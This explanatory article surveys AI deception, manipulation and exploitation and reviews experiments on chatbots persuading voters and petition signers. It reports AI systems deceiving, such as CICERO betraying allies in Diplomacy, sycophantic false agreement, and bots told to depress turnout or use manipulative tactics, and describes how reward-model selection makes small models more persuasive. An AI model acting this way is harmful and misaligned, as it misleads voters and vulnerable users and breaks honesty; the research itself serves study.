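# How AI deception harms voters and vulnerable users: the evidence and the ethics

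## What counts as deception, manipulation and exploitation by an AI system?

AI deception is the use of artificial intelligence to create false beliefs in people. It includes a fabricated video of a candidate, a cloned voice used to beg a grandparent for bail money, and a shopping assistant that hides who pays for its recommendations. Manipulation and exploitation are related, but a system can do either by taking advantage of someone's fear or loneliness, without telling them anything false. Much of the recent research concerns large language models, which learn from text and write replies, and chatbots, which are these models used in conversation.

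A company first trains a model to predict the next word in a large body of text. Further training, called post-training, then makes the model behave in a chosen way, often by rewarding the replies that human raters prefer. Whoever puts the chatbot into a product adds a system prompt, which is a set of written instructions that the user normally does not see. The model generates each reply from those instructions and the conversation so far.

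### Lying, misleading and deceiving

Lying is the narrowest of these ideas. On the traditional definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, intending the other person to believe it. The statement can be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, which he believes is false. The comrade happens to be there, so the prisoner has lied without deceiving anyone about where his comrade is.

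Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief, whether by a false statement, a fabricated image or a misleading selection of truths. Unlike lying, deception has to succeed, but it doesn't require a statement. Someone who wears a police uniform without being an officer isn't lying under the traditional definition, because clothes are not statements. Similarly, a deepfake (video, audio or an image made or altered by AI to show a real person doing or saying something they didn't) can make people believe something false even if its maker asserts nothing.

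The case people most often forget is misleading with the truth, which philosophers call paltering. Suppose a senator voted against a hospital bill in March and for a larger one in May. A chatbot that tells voters the senator has never supported hospital funding states a falsehood. One that accurately describes only the March vote says nothing false, but leaves voters with much the same belief. Or suppose a customer asks a shopping chatbot whether some headphones will last. The reply "Nine in ten buyers gave them five stars in the first week" may be true, but it seems to answer the question without giving any information about durability. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a blunter example, telling someone about real recent crashes to keep them off a plane.

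Researchers rarely test whether AI systems mislead with true statements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, sorted misleading outputs into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", meaning true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis. They reviewed 50 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. All 50 tested fabrication, nine tested omission, and three touched on distortion, though not as their main subject. A good honesty score is therefore weak evidence about the headphones case, and checking each sentence against the facts would not catch it either.

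### Persuading, manipulating and exploiting

Many researchers define persuasion broadly as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. In a Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) divide it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons, is open about its aim, and fails if the reasons do not survive the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of engaging it. On this view, which Carroll and colleagues share, deception is a kind of manipulation, because a person reasoning from false premises is not really being reasoned with.

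A chatbot campaigning for a bus levy is persuading voters if it explains that the levy costs a household $40 a year and shows the timetable the money would buy. If it detects that a voter is frightened of crime and mentions a stabbing at an unlit bus stop whenever the voter hesitates, it is manipulating them, even if the stabbing happened. The same distinction applies in a shop, where explaining what a child's car seat does in a crash is persuasion, but asking a hesitant customer what sort of parent would go without it is manipulation.

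Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each kind has counterexamples. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs work partly by non-rational means, but few people would call them manipulative. A teenager nagging for a phone hides nothing and tricks nobody, yet nagging looks like a clear case of manipulation. The nagging example matters for chatbots because Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and does not accept it has been coerced. This seems too simple. A companion app (a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant)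 may openly plead with its user not to log off. The user knows what the app is doing and is free to leave, but the pleading still works through guilt rather than by giving a reason to stay.

Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of a person's weakness, need or dependence. It does not require falsehood or trickery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) recounts a case from John Locke, in which a merchant who normally sells anchors for 100 pounds charges 5,000 to the captain of a ship in distress. The captain knows the price, agrees to it, and may well be better off with the anchor than without it. Locke condemns raising the price because one buyer is desperate, but does not object to a high price that the whole market pays. A sales chatbot does what the merchant did if it infers from a customer's messages that the heating has failed in January and raises its quote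 for a boiler. A political example would be a party's free legal chatbot that helps tenants fight eviction but releases the finished court form only to those who register as supporters.

### Where the deception comes from

Sometimes a person uses a model as a tool to deceive others. A fraudster might ask for a convincing letter from a bank, or a campaign worker might ask for forty fake testimonials. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the deceptive aim in such cases belongs to the human, unless the model itself selects misleading behaviour for its expected effect.

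A company can also build deception into a product, to mislead its users or to keep them from leaving. Web designers did this long before chatbots, with subscriptions that were easy to start and hard to cancel. A chatbot's operator can also use the system prompt to tell the assistant to favour one brand or discourage cancellations. Customers don't see these instructions, so the assistant looks to them like a friendly adviser.

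The remaining source is training, which can produce these behaviours without anyone intending them. Carroll and colleagues describe two main routes. Models imitate human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation, some of it too subtle to filter out easily. Training on human approval also rewards whatever wins approval, which may include a wrong answer given in an authoritative tone. Meta built a system called CICERO to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayals, and tried to make it largely honest. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined its game records in *AI Deception*. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England that it would defend England there, and, once England was convinced, told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because *Diplomacy* rewards betrayal, the case shows what optimising a system to win can produce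 despite its designers' efforts, but it is weak evidence of how often a customer-service bot behaves this way.

An AI system's output alone doesn't show why it made a false claim. Shi and colleagues imagine a model telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may have lacked accurate information and produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to the negative evidence but agreed with the user anyway because training rewarded agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The buyer wastes the same money in each case, but the remedies differ: better information for the first, different training rewards for the second, and a change of objective for the third. If a supplement seller wrote the objective into the system prompt, the seller is the one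 to investigate.

### Deceiving without a mind

Ordinary definitions of deception require an intention to mislead, and nobody has settled whether language models have intentions. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by defining deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which excludes isolated mistakes. They ask whether a system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human, and whether the pursuit of some other outcome, such as winning or pleasing users, explains that behaviour.

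Researchers disagree about whether ordinary error counts as deception. In *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) count an output as deception only if the listener's response benefits or could benefit the system, so they exclude hallucination, the fluent invention of facts. Shi and colleagues include it, at the low end of a scale that runs up to strategic deception. The narrower definition is more helpful for deciding who or what to blame, but the distinction may not matter to a traveller who misses a flight because a chatbot invented a visa rule.

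A more exact approach defines belief and intention themselves by behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise definitions from earlier work by Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli:

- An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false.
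- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing a policy. Guarantee the outcome in advance, and the agent would be content with a different policy.
- One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the first agent does not believe it.

A small war game illustrates the definition. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the player knows which. It can defend or retreat. An opponent sees the move and then decides whether to attack, which benefits the opponent only if the player is weak. The player scores 2 points for avoiding an attack, plus 1 for the move that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak player that retreats reveals its weakness, is attacked and scores 1. If it defends, the opponent doesn't attack, because nine in ten defenders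 are strong, and the weak player scores 2. The weak player therefore defends. If the opponent were never going to attack, whatever it saw, the weak player would retreat and score 3, so it defends with the intention of preventing an attack. The opponent acts on the false belief that the player is strong. The player doesn't count as believing this, because it defends whatever its type. The weak player's move therefore meets the definition of deception, and we can establish this without examining the internal states of either side.

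Real chatbots do not come with a table of payoffs, so a practical substitute is to change the incentive and see whether the chatbot's behavior changes. If a shopping assistant stops praising a supplement once the shop's commission is removed, the praise was partly due to the commission.

Shkolnikov shows why a single transcript cannot establish that a system is deceptive. A program could flip one coin to choose between "I will trade on insider information" and "I will not", and a second to choose whether to say it will admit this. A quarter of the time it would say that it will commit the crime and cover it up, though nothing in the program selected the cover-up for its effect on anyone. Even a model that does favour falsehoods when they are advantageous may have taken the strategy from its training text or its prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) holds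 that an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead, and that beliefs are harder to attribute to language models than to people or animals because a change of context changes them so easily.

These are good reasons to distrust headlines about scheming chatbots, but they matter less to the person using one. Shkolnikov acknowledges this, noting that even old poker-playing computers harmed gamblers. Doubt about a model's intentions doesn't excuse anyone either. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of what they build, and *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists other possible sources of intention: the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims, or effects that somebody should have foreseen.

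### Vulnerable to what?

A vulnerable user is a person whose age, health, isolation, distress or circumstances make a particular influence more likely to succeed or more harmful. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) discusses at length the philosopher Robert Goodin's view that vulnerability is a relation, in which a person is vulnerable to particular agents with respect to particular threats. For AI, it helps to specify the technique as well. A retired accountant may spot a forged invoice but still wire money to a voice that sounds like her grandson. A healthy 35-year-old man who moved house three weeks before an election is an easy target for a false message about where to vote, but perhaps for no other political message that year.

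Rogers and colleagues distinguish kinds of vulnerability by their source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body, needing things and depending on other people, and it varies with age, health and disability. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances and may pass quickly, as for an insured family waiting out a flood in emergency housing. Pathogenic vulnerability arises when abusive relationships, unjust institutions or well-meant but misguided interventions create new vulnerabilities or worsen old ones. Vulnerability created by a product fits this last kind. For example, a lonely person takes up a companion app for comfort, sees less of their friends as a result, and is then more exposed to whatever the app does next, including a price rise.

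Goodin thought that responsibility for vulnerable people falls on whoever is in a position to help, regardless of who caused the vulnerability. The philosopher Eva Kittay replied that how the vulnerability arose matters, and Rogers and colleagues agree with her. Her reply is persuasive when a product creates the vulnerability, since a company that cultivated a user's dependence seems to owe more than one that merely encountered it. Rogers and colleagues also warn against labelling whole groups as vulnerable, because this invites paternalism towards people who need no protection and overlooks vulnerable people outside those groups, such as the man who has just moved house.

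### How researchers measure an effect

To find out whether a message changes minds, researchers randomly assign some people to receive it and others, the control group, not to. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the message caused the difference.

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine such studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on questions of public policy, finance and health. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while the control group read information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal in its system prompt. In one condition they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive. Afterwards participants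 gave their opinion again and made choices with real consequences, including one about money.

The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to the effect of slanted text. That is less than the effect of a conversation compared with no material at all. Good arguments change people's opinions too, so a change of opinion is not enough to show manipulation. The researchers therefore counted manipulative tactics separately, and found that using more of them was not consistently associated with changing more minds.

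An invented example shows how the units work. Researchers recruit 10,000 voters and randomly choose half of them to be offered a conversation with a chatbot that argues for a new library. Of the 5,000 offered the conversation, 2,000 take it up.

| Group | People | Average support (0–100) | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5,000 | 50 | 48% |
| Offered the conversation | 5,000 | 52 | 51% |
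| – of whom had it | 2,000 | 58 | 60% |
| – of whom ignored it | 3,000 | 48 | 45% |

The offer raised average support by 2 points on the 100-point scale. It raised the share voting yes from 48% to 51%, an increase of 3 percentage points, or about 6% of the original share. Researchers also report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. If the standard deviation is 25 points, a 2-point change is 0.08 standard deviations. This lets readers compare studies that use different scales, but the same 2-point change would be 0.2 standard deviations if opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

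Any such figure has a margin of error due to chance. Here it is about 1 point either way, so the offer's true effect is probably between 1 and 3 points. With 1,000 voters instead of 10,000, the margin would be about 3 points, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

The random groups provide the better estimate of how the conversation affected the people who had it. If the offer did nothing to those who ignored it, the 2-point average gain across 5,000 people came entirely from the 2,000 who had the conversation, an average of 5 points each. By the same arithmetic, the 3 percentage points become 7.5. The 10-point gap between 58 and 48 is not a reliable estimate because people who accept a chat about libraries probably liked libraries to begin with.

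Being offered the message has an effect of 2 points, and receiving it has an effect of 5 points. An experiment that pays people to sit through a conversation measures something close to the 5-point effect. A campaign that can only send invitations should expect the 2-point effect, or a smaller one if fewer people accept.

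## How far can one conversation with a chatbot move a voter?

In an American presidential race, a short conversation with a chatbot moved people's stated votes by about two percentage points. The shifts were larger in Canadian and Polish elections, and they reached twenty points on some policy questions. Participants in all of these experiments were paid, so the results show the effect of having the conversation, not of being offered it.

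### Harris against Trump

Before the 2024 presidential election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans from two online survey panels for *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). Participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and their chance of voting from 0 to 100. They chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in the race, wrote a few sentences about it, and then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for Harris or for Trump.

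The system prompt contained the participant's scores and chosen topic, and instructed the bot to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based". The bot's second goal was to encourage voting among people who already favoured its candidate and discourage it among opponents, for instance by arguing that one vote changes nothing or that abstaining is a form of protest. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia (2025) reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' account. If the researchers are right, the experiment relied on deception, and a chatbot with a campaign's logo might be less persuasive.

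After the conversation, people who had talked to the pro-Trump bot were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris bot, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The experiment had no control group, so the 2.9 points are the gap between two groups pushed in opposite directions, and each bot accounts for only part of it. Voters who opposed a bot's candidate moved most. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, report that the pro-Harris bot shifted likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that the overall shift was "not a huge effect".

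The attempt to keep opponents at home failed. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris bot said they were almost as likely to vote as before, and so did Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump bot. At least half had started at 100, so their answers had plenty of room to fall. Encouraging supporters of the bot's own candidate worked slightly better, raising their stated chance of voting by about 2.5 points, mostly because of people who had not been certain to vote. The experiment offers little support for suppressing turnout by argument, but it did not test lying to people about when or where to vote.

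### Larger shifts elsewhere

Lin and colleagues first submitted only the presidential experiment and a smaller one on a Massachusetts ballot measure. When referees asked whether the results would hold for other models and electorates, the researchers added two experiments, conducted before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *Nature* published this exchange with the article, in a file of referees' reports and replies titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*.

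In Canada, 1,530 people talked to a bot supporting either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, 2,118 people talked to one supporting Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. This time no bot tried to discourage voting. With the standard instructions, the gap between the two groups was about 10 points on the 100-point scale in both countries, more than three times the American figure. The researchers also randomly varied the model, using GPT and DeepSeek in both countries and also Llama in Canada, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness.

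The Massachusetts measure proposed to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. For this experiment, Lin and colleagues did have a control group, whose members talked to a bot about why cats are better than dogs. Compared with that group, strong opponents of the measure moved 14.8 points towards voting yes after talking to a bot that supported it, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points towards voting no after talking to one that opposed it. Among people with less extreme views, those who talked to the "yes" bot ended up 22.7 points closer to voting yes than those who talked to the "no" bot. These groups were small. Only 99 people were strong opponents, and the true effect on them could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points.

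Lin and colleagues suggest that the presidential shift was smaller because Americans had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. That fits the psychedelics result, but a referee pointed out that the countries also differ in how polarised they are and how many parties compete. The experiments can't separate these explanations. If familiarity protects people, a chatbot would have the most influence over votes on obscure ballot measures and little-known candidates.

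The researchers also found that people who trusted AI moved more, and people heavily involved in politics moved less. Gender, education and race made no clear difference. There was some evidence that older people moved less, which is a reason not to assume that they are especially vulnerable to political chatbots. However, older people who join online survey panels may not be typical of their age group.

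### From points to votes

When voters move an average of three points on a 100-point scale, the share who change sides can be more or less than three percent. If every voter moves three points towards Harris, someone who goes from 95 to 92 still votes for Trump, and only Trump supporters within three points of the middle cross over. If three Trump supporters in every hundred voters go from 100 to 0 and nobody else moves, the average shift is the same, but three percent of the electorate has switched.

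One referee raised this problem and asked about the people who had changed sides. Two others, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected that the scale forced a contrast between the candidates, so a participant who scored 50 could like both, dislike both or not care. Lin and colleagues answered the first referee with a separate question about how participants would vote if the election were held that day.

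| Election | People given the standard instructions' bot | Gap on the 100-point scale | Gap in stated vote (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

Each gap compares people who talked to one candidate's bot with people who talked to the rival's. People moved less from their own earlier answers. The pro-Harris bot raised Harris's share by 2.1 percentage points, and the pro-Trump bot raised Trump's by 1.4. In Canada the rises were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for Poilievre. A campaign with the only chatbot in the race would probably see a change closer to these figures.

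People may not vote the way they say they will. Lin and colleagues did not measure how participants voted, and they explained the experiment to them before election day to avoid influencing the result.

One referee also argued that with dozens of outcomes and subgroups, some effects would look significant by chance. Lin and colleagues at first resisted, saying that they had registered their main predictions in advance, but the published version corrects for the number of tests, and the shifts in candidate preference remain significant by a wide margin. The same referee suspected that people who agree to chat with an AI are unusually open to persuasion. The researchers largely conceded this, and added that a campaign would struggle to get opposition voters to talk to its chatbot at all.

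### A month later

More than a month after the presidential experiment, 84% of the participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimate that about a third of the original 2.9-point shift remained, or roughly one point. If everyone who didn't return had gone back to their old view, about a quarter of the shift would have remained.

The evidence for that one point is weaker than it sounds. The researchers calculated it by comparing each person's change after a month with their change immediately after the conversation, which loses the protection of random assignment. Someone who reconsidered because they had just written a paragraph about the economy, and not because of the bot's replies, would count as lastingly persuaded. A direct comparison of the two randomly assigned groups gave a similar estimate, 26% of the original effect, but it was not statistically distinguishable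 from zero. In stated votes, a significant gap remained for Harris but not for Trump.

Lin and colleagues attribute this result to the smaller sample and the faded effect. They ran simulations showing that a direct comparison would often miss a real effect under these conditions. This is a fair defence of the method, but a lasting effect on candidate preference is still only likely, not demonstrated.

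### The less accurate side

The researchers had another AI model with web access score the accuracy of the bots' statements from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump bot's statements scored 22.5 points lower on average than the pro-Harris bot's. The bots supporting the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland also scored lower, but by only about 5 and 6 points. When Lin and colleagues had 12 other models write opening replies to American participants, every model's pro-Trump replies scored lower. On psychedelics, the bots on the two sides were about equally accurate.

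The scoring model's ratings of 207 news articles matched the average verdict of professional fact-checkers better than the fact-checkers matched one another. A politically balanced group of Americans also tended to agree with its verdicts on 80 of the bots' statements. But the published examples suggest the scores penalize one-sidedness as well as falsehood. One passage praising Harris for transparency scored 0, largely because it was "subjective and heavily biased". A passage defending Trump's education policy scored 20, partly because it left out what critics say. A peer reviewer had asked whether a claim that a candidate is competent can be fact-checked.

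It is reasonable to penalise one-sidedness, since accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand told AIhub in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). A 22-point gap in these scores is therefore not a count of lies. The researchers did not intend the gap, since they had told both bots to rely on facts. The scores also don't show whether the inaccurate claims helped to persuade anyone.

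### Chatbots against campaign advertising

Ordinary campaigning has little effect on how people vote. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research they had refereed, Vargiu and Nai (2025) write that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. They cite the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who drew on 49 field experiments with canvassing and other campaign contact and concluded that the best estimate of its effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Vargiu and Nai also judge the 2-to-3-point presidential shift to be larger than the average effect of an advertisement, citing experiments by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck.

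Bailey and Torres describe the chatbot's effect as roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. This comparison favors the chatbot because it sets the 3.9-point shift among likely Trump voters, who were especially responsive, against an average for advertising. Lin and colleagues were more modest in their reply to the referees, describing their effects as "not that much larger" than those of advertisements, particularly in the presidential race.

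Comparing separate studies is risky because their participants and questions differ. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots and a campaign-style video in the same experiment. In August 2025 they recruited 12,988 Americans and assigned each to one of two issues. On immigration, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that immigrants without legal status should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot that supported it, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Compared with the control group, the video raised the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

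On the other issue, the chatbots argued against a $15 federal minimum wage and raised opposition by 13.6 points. A technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used a result from an earlier study, in which a video had an effect of 9.7 points. After adjusting for differences between the two studies' participants, they estimated the video's effect at 5.9 points. The chatbots' effect was larger than either figure, but this comparison deserves less weight than the one on immigration.

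All four models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4) were more persuasive than the human video on immigration, with effects from 18.8 points for Grok to 22.4 for Claude. In a second experiment, with 6,157 people and newer models, the bots argued against whatever view the participant already held. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

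An ordinary campaign video moved support by 13.5 points in the survey, while advertising moves real vote choices by less than one point, so much of the difference must come from the setting. Participants were paying attention, judged a policy rather than a candidate, and gave their opinions immediately. Chen and colleagues also counted any level of agreement as support, so someone who went from "neither agree nor disagree" to mild agreement counted as a full convert. Comparing the chatbots' 20.3 points with the video's 13.5 is more informative than either number alone, and it suggests that the chatbots' effect was about 50% larger on immigration. Some of that advantage may come from the length of the conversation, because the bot wrote around 600 words and had far more room to argue than a one-minute video.

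Earlier research had not found such an advantage. The meta-analysis *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants and found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive conversations nor messages tailored to the recipient were clearly more persuasive than a generic AI-written message. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to more capable models, which is plausible because an experiment in a similar setting with an older version of Claude had found no significant advantage over human-made material.

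### From opinions to actions

The results so far all concern what people say, but Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured what people did. They recruited 14,779 adults in Britain across two experiments, with some people taking part in both, and assigned each participant one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. A chatbot then spent about seven minutes trying to persuade participants to sign, while a control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

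To sign the petition, participants who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it, and press a button. The researchers counted only those who finished. The chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 points in the second, which used new persuasion strategies.

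The chatbot had smaller effects on donations and fundraising. In the first experiment, participants gave the organisation an extra 8 pence on average out of a bonus payment. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with it when offered the chance to switch to another charity. They clicked a screen slightly more often to raise money, but this result depended on a single petition, about child poverty. In the second experiment, the chatbot raised the share who chose the organisation over an alternative by 6.1 points.

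Changes in people's opinions were a poor guide to changes in their behavior. In the second experiment, the conversation that raised signing by almost 20 percentage points raised support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18, which is not distinguishable from zero.

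This finding compares versions of a chatbot, not individuals, so it doesn't mean that people who changed their minds failed to sign. It also rests on few data points, and in the second experiment every strategy raised signing by a similar amount, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so a modest correlation would be hard to detect. Still, anyone choosing a campaign chatbot by how far it shifts opinions might well pick the wrong one, and the large shifts in Canada and Poland may be weaker evidence about behaviour than they seem.

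A further analysis offers an explanation. Changes of opinion came mainly from people who had not supported the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but its result resembles that of the presidential experiment, where the bots shifted the preferences of their candidate's opponents but raised the intention to vote only among that candidate's supporters. A chatbot may be more useful for getting sympathetic people to act than for converting the other side, and a survey of opinions would largely miss that effect. But people can sign a petition in a minute or two while the conversation is still fresh, whereas voters usually have to remember to vote days or weeks later.

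## What makes AI-written arguments persuasive, and does falsehood help?

Chatbots change political opinions mainly by supplying many relevant factual claims. Knowing personal details about the listener adds little, and manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear do not reliably help. False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones. They help most in arguing for conclusions that the facts do not support, such as conspiracy theories.

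### Size, training and instructions

Much of the evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, wrote down their reasons, and then talked to a model instructed to move them towards a set position. After about nine minutes, on average, they rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers randomly varied the model, its training, its instructions and the information it had about the participant, to estimate the effect of each separately.

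The average version of the chatbot moved opinions by 9.4 points. The table shows how much each change added.

| Change | Extra persuasion (points on the 100-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A reward model to choose replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| A reward model to choose replies (commercial models) | 0.6 |
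| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word text | 2.9 to 3.6 |

Larger models are more persuasive when everything else is equal. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points to the shift in opinion. This pattern disappeared among commercial models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. The August 2024 version, probably the same size as the later one, moved them by only 8.6 points. The difference between the two versions presumably comes from OpenAI's post-training, which outsiders cannot inspect.

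The researchers also did some post-training of their own, using a reward model to score the chatbot's replies. They built this second model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how far a participant's opinion would move. In new conversations the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. If someone objected to the cost of a bus subsidy, one draft might tell a commuter's story and another might cite passenger numbers. The reward model would pick whichever looked more like the replies that had moved people before.

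Choosing among a model's drafts raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of the previous year, without any company's safeguards. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were too similar. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations had no measurable effect on persuasion.

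Instructions mattered about as much as the reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategies, and presenting facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's own views before arguing both did worse than that, though campaigners think well of both techniques.

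Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. Earlier experiments by Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, but they were smaller and could easily have missed one. Some of the conversations' advantage may come from their length, as in the comparison with the campaign video.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

Microtargeting means fitting a message to the known traits of one person or small group. It became notorious after the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data from 50 million voters to target advertisements in the 2016 American presidential election. Language models make it easy to write a different message for every voter, but experiments have had mixed results on whether this makes the messages more persuasive.

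In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds of a person agreeing more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with the information was more persuasive than a human without it 64.4% of the time.

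That comparison changes both the opponent and the information, so it can't isolate the effect of tailoring. GPT-4 without personal information had odds 21.9% higher than the human's. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so tailoring raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%, with a margin of error from a 3% fall to a 128% rise. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but Salvi and colleagues reported in an *Author Correction* (2026) that they had made a calculation error and the difference is not significant. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly cites 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and its experiment personalised every persuasive message partly on that basis.

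*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared targeted and untargeted AI messages. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political messages for Americans, tailoring some to the recipient's real attributes and some to false ones, and leaving the rest untargeted. The untargeted messages moved opinions by 6.2 points, the correctly targeted ones by 4.8 and the wrongly targeted ones by 3.1. The difference between the untargeted and correctly targeted messages was not statistically significant, and giving GPT-4 more attributes made no clear difference. People aged 46 or over responded more to targeted messages than younger people did. This deserves follow-up because fraudsters and campaigns often target older people.

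Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. Such mistakes can make a message less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic appeals in both experiments, while correctly personalised appeals beat generic ones in only one.

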